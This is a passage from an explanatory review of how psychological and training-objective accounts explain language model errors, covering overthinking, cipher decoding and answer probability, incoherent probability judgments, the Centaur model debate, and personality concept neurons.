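Most of the other cases lack a discriminating test like the opposite predictions about "some" and "or". In OpenAI's GPT-5, high reasoning effort made the "not all" reading of "some" 21 points less common and the "not both" reading of "or" 19 points less common. But the "not all" reading became more common in DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Claude's result reversed when the answers were no longer "yes" and "no".

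The default-and-cancel account also needed an extra assumption to succeed. An ordinary sentence like "some boys play" gives a listener no reason to cancel "not all", so Kou and colleagues had to assume that models use their reasoning to check what strictly follows from the words. This is a claim about how developers train models, and their more specific version, that training on checkable answers causes this, did not hold up well.

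One test cut off the reasoning at different points and made the model answer, to show when its reading changed. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning text, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% once the reasoning was complete. The early rise fits the effort account, and the later fall fits the default-and-cancel account. But the larger Qwen3 model showed only the fall.

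### Explanations without psychology

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, also cut off models' reasoning partway, but without using any theory of human thought. They call overthinking harmful if a model would have answered correctly at some earlier point but ends with a wrong answer. On questions about images and diagrams, this happened in about 4% to over 20% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Most of these errors came from faulty logic or a new misreading of the image, and few came from arithmetic.

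Reasoning can still improve a model's accuracy overall despite these rates. MM-Eureka lost a correct answer on 11% of problems in a mathematics test, but its accuracy rose from 39% without reasoning to 48% with it. A model may also reach the right answer by chance at one of the many points where its reasoning is cut off. But Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%), which one wouldn't expect if chance were the main cause.

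*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step is correct 98% of the time and any error makes the answer wrong, a 50-step answer will be right only about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts this explanation with its own, that limited attention capacity causes the errors.

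Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so a correlation between the two may not show that length causes the errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or intend. It also found that limiting the reasoning reduced these failures, which is better evidence that length itself does harm.

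Explanations based on length or drift are little help in predicting which tasks models will do worse on, because they would apply to any task with equally long reasoning. Liu and colleagues could name likely tasks in advance. But accumulating errors could explain why GPT-4o lost accuracy even on faces with different descriptions, where verbal overshadowing gives the wrong prediction.

The content of a model's reasoning affects how it interprets "some". Kou and colleagues started the reasoning of Qwen3.5-9B with one of three sentences of equal length. When the sentence was about what the speaker meant to convey, the model chose "not all" 45% of the time, compared with 12% after a neutral sentence and 5% after one about strict logic. Without any reasoning, the figure was 40%. An explanation based only on the number of reasoning steps would not predict these differences.

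### Do the original losses persist?

Nobody appears to have published results for current reasoning models on the six tasks. The newest reasoning model that Liu and colleagues tested was o1-preview, from 2024, and they tested it on only two of the tasks. Written reasoning already lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by just three points on faces and not at all on grammars, although its grammar score without it was much lower than GPT-4o's.

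Reasoning can still make newer models worse at some tasks. The GPT-5 results are one example, although they concern interpretation. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but sometimes led models to abandon correct first answers to questions about everyday physics.

Repeating the six tasks with a model that reasons more carefully would also help to separate the explanations. Such a model could check every pair of letters in the grammar task, so the loss there should disappear if careless reasoning caused it. But the loss on faces that share a description should remain if words are a poor way to represent a face.

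## Predicting errors from the training objective alone

The predictions about overthinking came from theories of how people think. A computational account instead derives a model's likely errors from its training objective.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) illustrate the approach with birds in *Embers of Autoregression*. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds and retrieve them months later, while scrub jays depend much less on stored seeds. One would expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and they do. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text, a task called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where a simple rule alone determines the answer.

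The method, John Anderson's rational analysis, still comes from psychology. Salvatore and colleagues also used it to explain position effects. Anderson described a mind by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, these become the training task, the training text and the architecture.

### Why probability should matter

The main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". If $x$ is a coded message and $y$ a possible decoding, Bayes' rule gives

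$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is how probable the decoding is as ordinary text, and $P(x\mid y)$ is how well it fits the coded message. For a perfect decoder, the fit is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, so $P(y)$ makes no difference. But a trained network is rarely that exact, and if a wrong answer has some fit, a high $P(y)$ can lead the network to choose it.

Suppose there are only two candidates, and "a bridge of their own" is 1,000 times as probable as "a bridge of their owl" (an invented ratio).

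| Right word | Fit of the right word | Fit of the wrong word | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| own | 0.9 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |
| owl | 0.9 | 0.01 | 8% |
| owl | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 90% |

In the first two rows, the model knows the cipher equally well, but it almost always fails on the improbable sentence. In the third row, it knows the cipher better and usually succeeds. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they calculated the two quantities separately, not that they actually do so.

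The same reasoning led to two more predictions. Models should do worse on tasks that are rare in their training text, even if the tasks are no harder, because the models will estimate fit less accurately. An improbable question should usually reduce accuracy less than an improbable answer, because networks often generalise to new inputs, whereas $P(y)$ affects the answer whenever the model is at all uncertain.

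### Results on GPT-4

In the published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences in rot-13, but only 13% of improbable ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When it put reversed sentences back in order, it scored 97% on probable sentences and 53% on improbable ones. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, a number that appears less often in text.

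GPT-4 also sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. It sorted 82% of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order, two orders that people mention about equally often. A general difficulty with reversing an order is therefore unlikely to explain the gap for words.

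Someone who merely expected models to be good at what they have practised could have predicted much of this, but the content of the errors is more distinctive. When McCoy and colleagues replaced a word in a natural sentence with a similar but implausible one, GPT-4 produced the natural sentence more often than the right answer. In one case it turned "owl" back into "own". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it once answered "To be or not to be". The formula implies such errors, because $P(y)$ determines the answer when all candidates fit about equally well.

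Another test compared encoding sentences, by shifting each letter 13 places, with decoding them. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by 13 twice restores the original, and the two tasks are the same operation. GPT-4 still decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21%, and the correct output of encoding looks like gibberish. Improbable questions had little effect on accuracy in most tasks. The exception was recalling birthdays, which can't be worked out from a name. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the people mentioned most often in web text and 23% of those mentioned least.

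These predictions were novel and mostly correct, and none required a construct such as memory or attention. But they don't show that the errors are unique to machines. People also process probable sentences more easily, and McCoy and colleagues did not give people the same tasks.

### How much of the effect remains

OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, so next-word prediction was no longer its only important objective. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. The model also wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

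The effect of task rarity on o1-preview's accuracy had mostly disappeared. The model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens on the rarer second-letter version. Gaps in accuracy returned when the tasks were harder, such as when all the words to be sorted began with "i".

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o on shift ciphers of real English words and of nonsense words. With a shift of 3, it decoded 100% of the real texts and 28% of the nonsense. With the less common shift of 9, it decoded 68% and 32%. They suggest that the model has memorised the coded forms of common words. Memorisation can't easily explain McCoy and colleagues' results, because their least probable sentences were real words in a scrambled order. But Musawi and Lu also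 found that GPT-4o wrote out its steps only when decoding, which suggests that it had more practice at decoding than encoding. The same could be true of GPT-4, and would explain why it decodes better than it encodes, without any effect of answer probability.

Researchers don't seem to have repeated the original tests on the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5.1 shows signs of the effect. *Rashid* (2026) tested it on coded text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, and it consistently guessed that the original language was English, the most common language in web text. However, a person who couldn't break the code might make the same guess.

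Counting errors are a clearer problem for the account. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models from 2024 and 2025 to count lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B counted ten items correctly every time but eleven only 5% of the time, and it often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Llama usually undercounted, while OLMo's errors were concentrated on a few mid-sized numbers. All these models were first trained on next-token prediction, so that objective alone can't explain why their errors differ.

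Differences in training text might explain them. OLMo's training text is public, so Ait Hou and colleagues could check how often each number appears in a sample of 50,000 documents. Frequency correlated with OLMo's accuracy at 0.66 overall, but at −0.12 for lists of eight or more. The overall correlation may arise because small numbers are both common and easy to count to. Such a result could refute the account, although eight list lengths is a small number and the sample may not represent the full training text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others, so a model that makes many errors unrelated to probability can prove them wrong, but a model that makes no errors can't.

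### Incoherent probability judgments

Psychologists and researchers who start from the training objective have both offered explanations for one error that people and models share. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. Consistent answers should satisfy identities such as

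$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

People's answers to these questions usually add up to more than zero. The surplus roughly doubles in identities that have two more positive terms than negative ones, and it nearly vanishes when there are equally many of each. All four models showed this pattern. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' answers also varied most for probabilities near 0.5, as people's do. This second similarity is weaker evidence, because noisy answers on a scale from 0 to 1 have less room to vary near the ends.

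One explanation for people is the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a person imagines $N$ cases, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the result with a prior expectation that pulls the judgment towards 0.5. If the underlying probability is $\theta$ and the strength of the prior is $\beta$, the average judgment is

$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, the average judgment is $0.8\theta+0.1$. Underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 satisfy the identity above, but the judgments become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the first two add up to 0.10 more than the third. A rival theory has no prior and assumes that people misread some of the imagined cases. If they misread 10% of them, the average judgment is again $0.8\theta+0.1$. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish between the two theories.

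Zhu and Griffiths's own explanation starts from next-token prediction. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next item in a sequence is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity that generated the sequence. They identify this quantity with the probability of the event, which gives a formula much like the Bayesian Sampler's. One assumption is that the order of the items doesn't matter, which they admit may not strictly hold for text.

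The derivation also doesn't explain why the judgments are incoherent. A Bayesian reasoner with one consistent set of beliefs would satisfy every identity, because averages of consistent probabilities are consistent. The surplus appears only if the model applies a separate prior to each question, which the training objective doesn't require.

A more direct argument from the objective would be that people write down incoherent judgments and models learn to imitate them. On this account, better models should reproduce human incoherence more faithfully, whereas the Bayesian Sampler predicts that they should become more coherent, because a better sampler has a larger $N$. In both the GPT and Llama families, the larger model was more coherent. The psychological theory therefore made the better prediction here, although two pairs of models are not much evidence and the models in each pair may differ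 in more than size.

Newer models fit neither explanation well. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probabilities from which one could calculate it:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

For example, $X$ might be that a claim is true, and $z$ might be whether its source is careful or careless. The direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

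If these errors came from a pull towards 0.5, the probabilities of three possible causes would add up to more than 1 (1.1 with the values above), but the models almost always passed such checks. A pull towards 0.5 should also have made the models err in the same direction on the same questions. On one set of questions, however, DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be above the calculated ones and Gemini's below. If the models used longer reasoning to imagine more cases, one might also expect it to go with greater coherence, but it didn't. However, Potash put the relevant evidence in the prompt, so these models could calculate the probabilities, while Zhu and Griffiths' models had to estimate them. Asking the newer models the original weather questions would be a fairer test.

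### What the objective leaves out

Correctly predicting an error from the objective reveals little about how the model produces it. Ait Hou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors and recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one. Three models became almost perfect when told to list the items before counting. The models had therefore represented the right number but failed to use it. The same error can also have different causes in different models. Reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward step corrected 20 to 25% of errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in a Gemma model that made the same kind of error.

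Some researchers have used the training problem to decide which mechanisms to look for. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* uses next-token prediction to derive what information a model's vectors should contain, then tests whether they contain it. Numbers in text begin with 1 about 30% of the time and with 9 less than 5% of the time. *Benford's Curse* (2025) links this imbalance to models' numerical errors and traces the resulting bias mainly to their feed-forward networks.

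Training after next-word prediction is a more serious complication. McCoy and colleagues left it out of their original analysis because they assumed that next-word prediction, which takes up much more of the training, would have more influence. But the length of a training phase can be a poor guide to its effect. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a transformer had to judge whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Its accuracy stayed near 50% throughout next-token training, then rose as soon as reinforcement learning began to reward correct answers.

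Later training can also create new tendencies. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruct models avoid round numbers when choosing a number, but base models don't. The next-word prediction objective alone gives no reason to expect this difference.

McCoy and colleagues interpret the o1 results as support for their approach, since training on reasoning would explain the higher accuracy and training on next-word prediction would explain the remaining sensitivity to probability. But researchers can use two objectives to explain almost any mixture of improvement and failure afterwards. To make a prediction, they would have to specify in advance how much each objective contributes. They could do this with copies of one model saved during reinforcement learning, by predicting how quickly the effect of probability should fade on tasks that the training rewards and on tasks that it doesn't.

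## What a psychological explanation adds to a mechanistic one

Researchers have found attention heads that continue repeated lists and others that help a model find an object in an image. Once researchers know which parts produce a behaviour, it's reasonable to ask why they still need words like "memory" and "search". Critics think these words mislead researchers, while defenders think they capture regularities that a description of heads and neurons would leave out. Philosophers and computer scientists had much of this argument about brains and older AI programs decades before language models existed.

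### Naming parts after abilities

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". Naming a loop "UNDERSTAND" makes the program seem to understand before anyone has tested it, and McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be fooled. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remedy, which is to call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince people that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

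The same test works for neural networks. The term "self-attention" fails it because only the name suggests a resemblance to human attention. "Induction head" does better because its definition specifies which token the head attends to, so a researcher could call it H17 and still make all the same predictions.

Mitchell extends the warning to the names of tests. By 2021, the best machines had outscored people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and one headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only a small part of what their names suggest, and machines could do well on many of them by learning statistical shortcuts.

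Mitchell thinks such names can influence experts without their noticing, even when the names are meant only as shorthand. IBM's scientists, for example, could have known that their Watson program didn't read the way people do and still been influenced by the word "read". Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms are widespread and increasingly common in work on language models. They accept that the terms are often useful, but argue that the terms bring in assumptions that may hold research back, such as that a model has to reason in natural language.

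McDermott's complaint was about names that come before the evidence, so it doesn't count against a construct that has already made successful predictions. The programmers McDermott criticised had also written the loop they were naming. Because nobody writes the attention heads of a transformer, a construct applied to a network is a hypothesis about what training has produced, and researchers can test it.

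### Centaur and the step from behaviour to process

Even a well-designed test measures behaviour, and different processes can produce the same behaviour. Researchers have recently argued about this in the case of Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments containing over ten million human decisions. Centaur predicts people's choices well across many kinds of experiment, and its developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

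In one of the experiments, the two-step task, a player chooses between two rockets, A and B. Each rocket flies to its own planet with probability 0.7 and to the other planet with probability 0.3. On the planet it reaches, the player chooses between two aliens, one of whom may hand over treasure.

Suppose rocket A makes one of its rarer trips to planet B, and the player finds treasure. A player who simply repeats whatever was rewarded will choose rocket A again. A player who plans will work out the value of each rocket $a$ from where it tends to go:

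$$Q(a)=\sum_{s}T(a,s)\,V(s)$$

Here $T(a,s)$ is the probability that rocket $a$ reaches planet $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of that planet. If the treasure raises the value of planet B by 0.1, the value of rocket A rises by 0.03 and that of rocket B by 0.07, so the planner becomes more inclined to switch to rocket B. People's choices mix repeating and planning.

So a good experiment can distinguish two processes by behaviour alone. But this experiment can't do that for Centaur, because Centaur learned from people's choices in the same task. It would reproduce the human mixture whether it plans or has only learned what people tend to do after each kind of trip.

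In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people. They gave the two-step task to five language models that lacked Centaur's training but could draw on information about the task's rewards from 150 simulated games. For each of 300 human decisions, they sampled 150 answers from a model and used the proportion that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice. The models predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

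Da Pelo and colleagues call this comparison descriptive, because Centaur's score comes from exact probabilities and theirs from samples. The comparison also covers only one task, while Centaur's developers tested the model on many. But a rough tie is enough for their argument, because if systems with different training all fit the data about equally well, the fit can't show which process any of them uses.

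Their evidence that Centaur lacks the human process is weaker. They list features a system would need to do the task as people do, and give Centaur one-sixth of the available points, for keeping the first choice available until the reward arrives. It loses points because its weights don't change during the task and because it has no explicit representation of the rockets' probabilities. But a transformer can learn from its prompt without changing its weights, and its internal vectors might contain the probabilities even if nobody put them there. Researchers could look for that information and reverse it, and if Centaur plans, it should then start to prefer the other rocket.

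Centaur's developers needed more than its predictions to explain how people choose. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. The developers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple two-rule strategy did not, and revised the strategy until it fitted the data as well as Centaur. The revised strategy weighs the number of good ratings against the opinion of the most reliable expert. Anyone can understand this strategy and work out what it implies for a new pair of products, whereas getting a prediction from Centaur requires running it.

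Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, ask what would make a match between people and a model informative. They point out that a model can fit the data well overall and still fail in the one condition the experiment was designed around. They also think a match in a single model proves at most that such a match is possible. Comparing models that differ in architecture or training can show which features the match depends on.

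A match also depends on a linking hypothesis, Shah and colleagues' term for an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measurement. For example, researchers often assume that people read a word more slowly when a model gives it a low probability, but larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better. The number of reasoning tokens a model writes is an even less certain measure of effort, because the written reasoning may not have determined the answer.

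### Experiments in the training data

Centaur's developers deliberately trained it on psychological experiments, but an ordinary language model's training data may happen to include published descriptions of the same experiments. The model could then produce a famous result by imitating those descriptions, or avoid a famous human error because the right answer was in its training data. Hagendorff and colleagues report that earlier language models shared many human reasoning biases, and that these biases have largely disappeared in later models. The later models may reason better, or their training data may have included the tests.

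Outsiders often can't check what a model was trained on. Da Pelo and colleagues note that the training text of Llama 3.1 70B is not public, so the model may already have been trained on text about brain imaging before Centaur's developers compared its internal vectors with brain scans.

Memorisation is also a testable explanation, because a model that has only memorised an experiment should stop showing the effect when researchers change the names, numbers and story. Centaur passed such a test when it still predicted people's choices after magic carpets replaced the rockets in the story. But the new version had the same structure, so a learned pattern of human choices would have worked as well as planning.

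Rewording an experiment is therefore not enough if a model has learned its general form. A better test includes cases where the familiar answer is wrong, like the faux pas stories in which the character did know the crucial fact. Two other kinds of results are also safer evidence: results that no psychologist has published, since a model can't have read about them, and results from small networks that researchers train from scratch on random lists.

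### Laws that leave out the mechanism

The best-known philosophical defence of psychological explanation is Jerry Fodor's 1974 argument that sciences other than physics can have laws of their own. One of his examples was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common, so nobody could restate the law in physical terms. If psychological states are like money in this respect, a brain and a machine could obey the same psychological law through different mechanisms.

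Fodor was building on functionalism, which Hilary Putnam had introduced in 1960. Functionalism defines a mental state by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Da Pelo and colleagues mostly criticise a more radical version in which matching inputs and outputs is enough. Putnam's version also requires internal states that interact in the right way, and a huge table of stored answers could match everything a person says without having them. A functionalist should therefore also want to know what happens inside Centaur.

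Transformers and Mamba models lend some support to Fodor's argument. Both retrieve the next item of a repeated list, although only transformers have induction heads.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected to this kind of argument with the example of jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the samples tested so far were jadeite, the results would be weak evidence about nephrite. Similarly, if retrieval depends on different mechanisms in a transformer and in Mamba, a new finding about one is weak evidence about the other. A defender of Fodor could answer that both networks learned to predict text, and that this shared objective might make their behaviour similar in other ways. That is plausible, but researchers would have to show it for each effect. Fodor's argument allows for psychological laws about networks but doesn't show that any exist.

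Hagendorff and colleagues make a more practical case for studying behaviour. Companies don't disclose the weights of many of the best models, and even when weights are public, behaviour is often too complex to predict from what researchers understand about the weights. Many interesting behaviours appear only in models with billions of parameters, and behavioural experiments work much the same way on large models as on small ones. Behaviour is also what users ultimately care about.

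These are good reasons to run the experiments, but they don't make psychological interpretations of the results more likely to be true. If a model's weights are closed, outside researchers can't run the ablation that might refute an interpretation, so they depend more on controls. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore stress ruling out other explanations of a behaviour.

### Alien minds

Some AI alignment researchers suggest keeping psychology's experimental methods but dropping its human categories. They treat language models as "alien minds" and draw lessons from animal research. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes how scientists once believed that humans were uniquely good at recognising faces, because they had tested other primates mostly on human faces. Those primates turned out to be excellent at recognising faces of their own species.

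On this view, asking a base model exam questions is a similar mistake, because the model learned to continue text, not to answer questions. Researchers would do better to begin by observing how it continues different texts and to develop categories from the patterns. Language models are convenient to study this way because researchers can change one word and rerun the same conversation, with the model having no memory of the first attempt. They can also compare copies saved at different stages of training.

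It is hard to know what to look for because there are endless ways to vary a prompt. Human psychology supplies specific hypotheses, as feature integration theory did for visual search.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, recommend starting with human abilities as a guide to what to look for, but not as a standard that a model has to meet. As researchers learn more about a model's mechanisms, they may end up with categories that have no human equivalent.

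### The opposite bias

Millière and Rathkopf also argue that insisting on human-like processes is a bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model that adds using a method people don't use can still add, provided the method is a general procedure. If it has only memorised a table of sums, it can't really add, because it will fail on new numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this bias with what de Waal called anthropodenial, the opposite error to reading too many human traits into a model.

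In Da Pelo and colleagues' scoring, Centaur loses points because it lacks the human memory limit of three or four items. This penalty is fair if the question is whether Centaur explains how people do the task, but it's irrelevant to whether Centaur can plan.

Another form of the bias is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

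Millière and Rathkopf limit this defence by looking at the mechanism. A failure doesn't count against an ability if its cause lies outside the parts that produce success.

Small transformers that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock so that 9 + 5 = 2, illustrate the distinction between competence and performance. These networks develop a general method for adding, but for a while the answers they memorised earlier interfere with it, and they still get new sums wrong. From their behaviour alone, they would seem to have learned nothing general. Researchers could see the method only by examining the networks' internals, but the distinction between competence and performance gave them a reason not to interpret the errors as a lack of general learning.

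### Functional analysis as a sketch

Psychologists often explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler steps, such as storing a letter, comparing it with the next one and responding. In 2011, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver proposed that this kind of functional analysis is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. To complete it, researchers have to find the parts that carry out each step. If a step has no such parts, they have to revise the analysis.

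Researchers had to add a record of progress to the psychological explanation that the vision-language model Molmo "attends to one object at a time". The context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human memory fits only one of the two types of induction head.

A follower of Fodor might object that some explanations leave out the parts on purpose. If we add attention heads to our account of how a model retrieves the next item, it no longer covers Mamba, which has none. Piccinini and Craver could accept the general account as long as someone can fill in the details separately for each network, but they would still consider it incomplete without them.

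Neural networks raise a further problem, because a step in an analysis may have no components of its own. Many components could each contribute a little to the step while also doing other things. The analysis could then predict behaviour well even though researchers could never find a separate component for each step.

Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can also make the opposite mistake of finding, in a network's internal activity, a concept that contributes little to what the network does. A researcher who expects to find a human concept is then likely to see one.

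### Neurons for personality concepts

Researchers can find a concept in a model and still be far from controlling the model's behaviour, as a study of personality concepts shows. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) gave language models the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked them to name which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each statement describes.

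Researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the trait from the internal vectors at each layer. In all the models, the classifier was accurate from about a fifth of the way through the network to the end. They then looked for neurons in the feed-forward networks that were more active for statements about one trait than for the others.

To test whether these neurons matter, they set the neurons for a target trait in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to unusually high values and those for the statement's actual trait to unusually low ones. If the neurons determine how the model interprets the statement, both the classifier's output and the model's answer should change to the target trait.

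| Neurons changed | What was measured | Changed to the target trait |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of those in layer 16 | Classifier's reading | Over 80% of trials for some traits |
| Those in layer 16 only | Model's answer | Close to 0% |
| 30% of those in the whole model | Model's answer | Up to about 50% |

The difference was largest when the researchers changed only layer 16, which strongly affected the classifier but had almost no effect on the answer. Changing neurons throughout the model worked better, but the model often answered with the wrong trait, such as "extraversion" when the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality. The effect was small for conscientiousness and open-mindedness.

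The effect on the classifier is weaker evidence than it looks. Harada and Hamada chose the neurons because they distinguish the traits, and the classifier distinguishes the same traits using the vectors those neurons feed into. Changing the neurons was therefore very likely to change the classifier's output, whether or not the model uses the information to answer.

Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract the intervention. Alternatively, the model's answer may never have depended much on these neurons. One could test this by changing layer 16 and applying the classifiers to later layers. If other parts counteract the change, the classifiers should gradually go back to detecting the original trait in later layers. If they continue to detect the target trait while the answer stays the same, the answer must depend on something else.

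The task was to recognise descriptions of extraversion, which a quiet person can do as well as a talkative one, so even complete control over the answers would not show that these are "extraversion neurons" in the usual sense. In psychology, extraversion is a tendency that appears across many situations, which gives researchers further tests that they would not get from a list of neurons. If these are extraversion neurons, making them more active should make the model's own stories and conversations more outgoing, without changing its grammar or factual knowledge. If only its answers on the recognition task changed, it would be more accurate to say that the neurons help the model recognise descriptions of extraversion.
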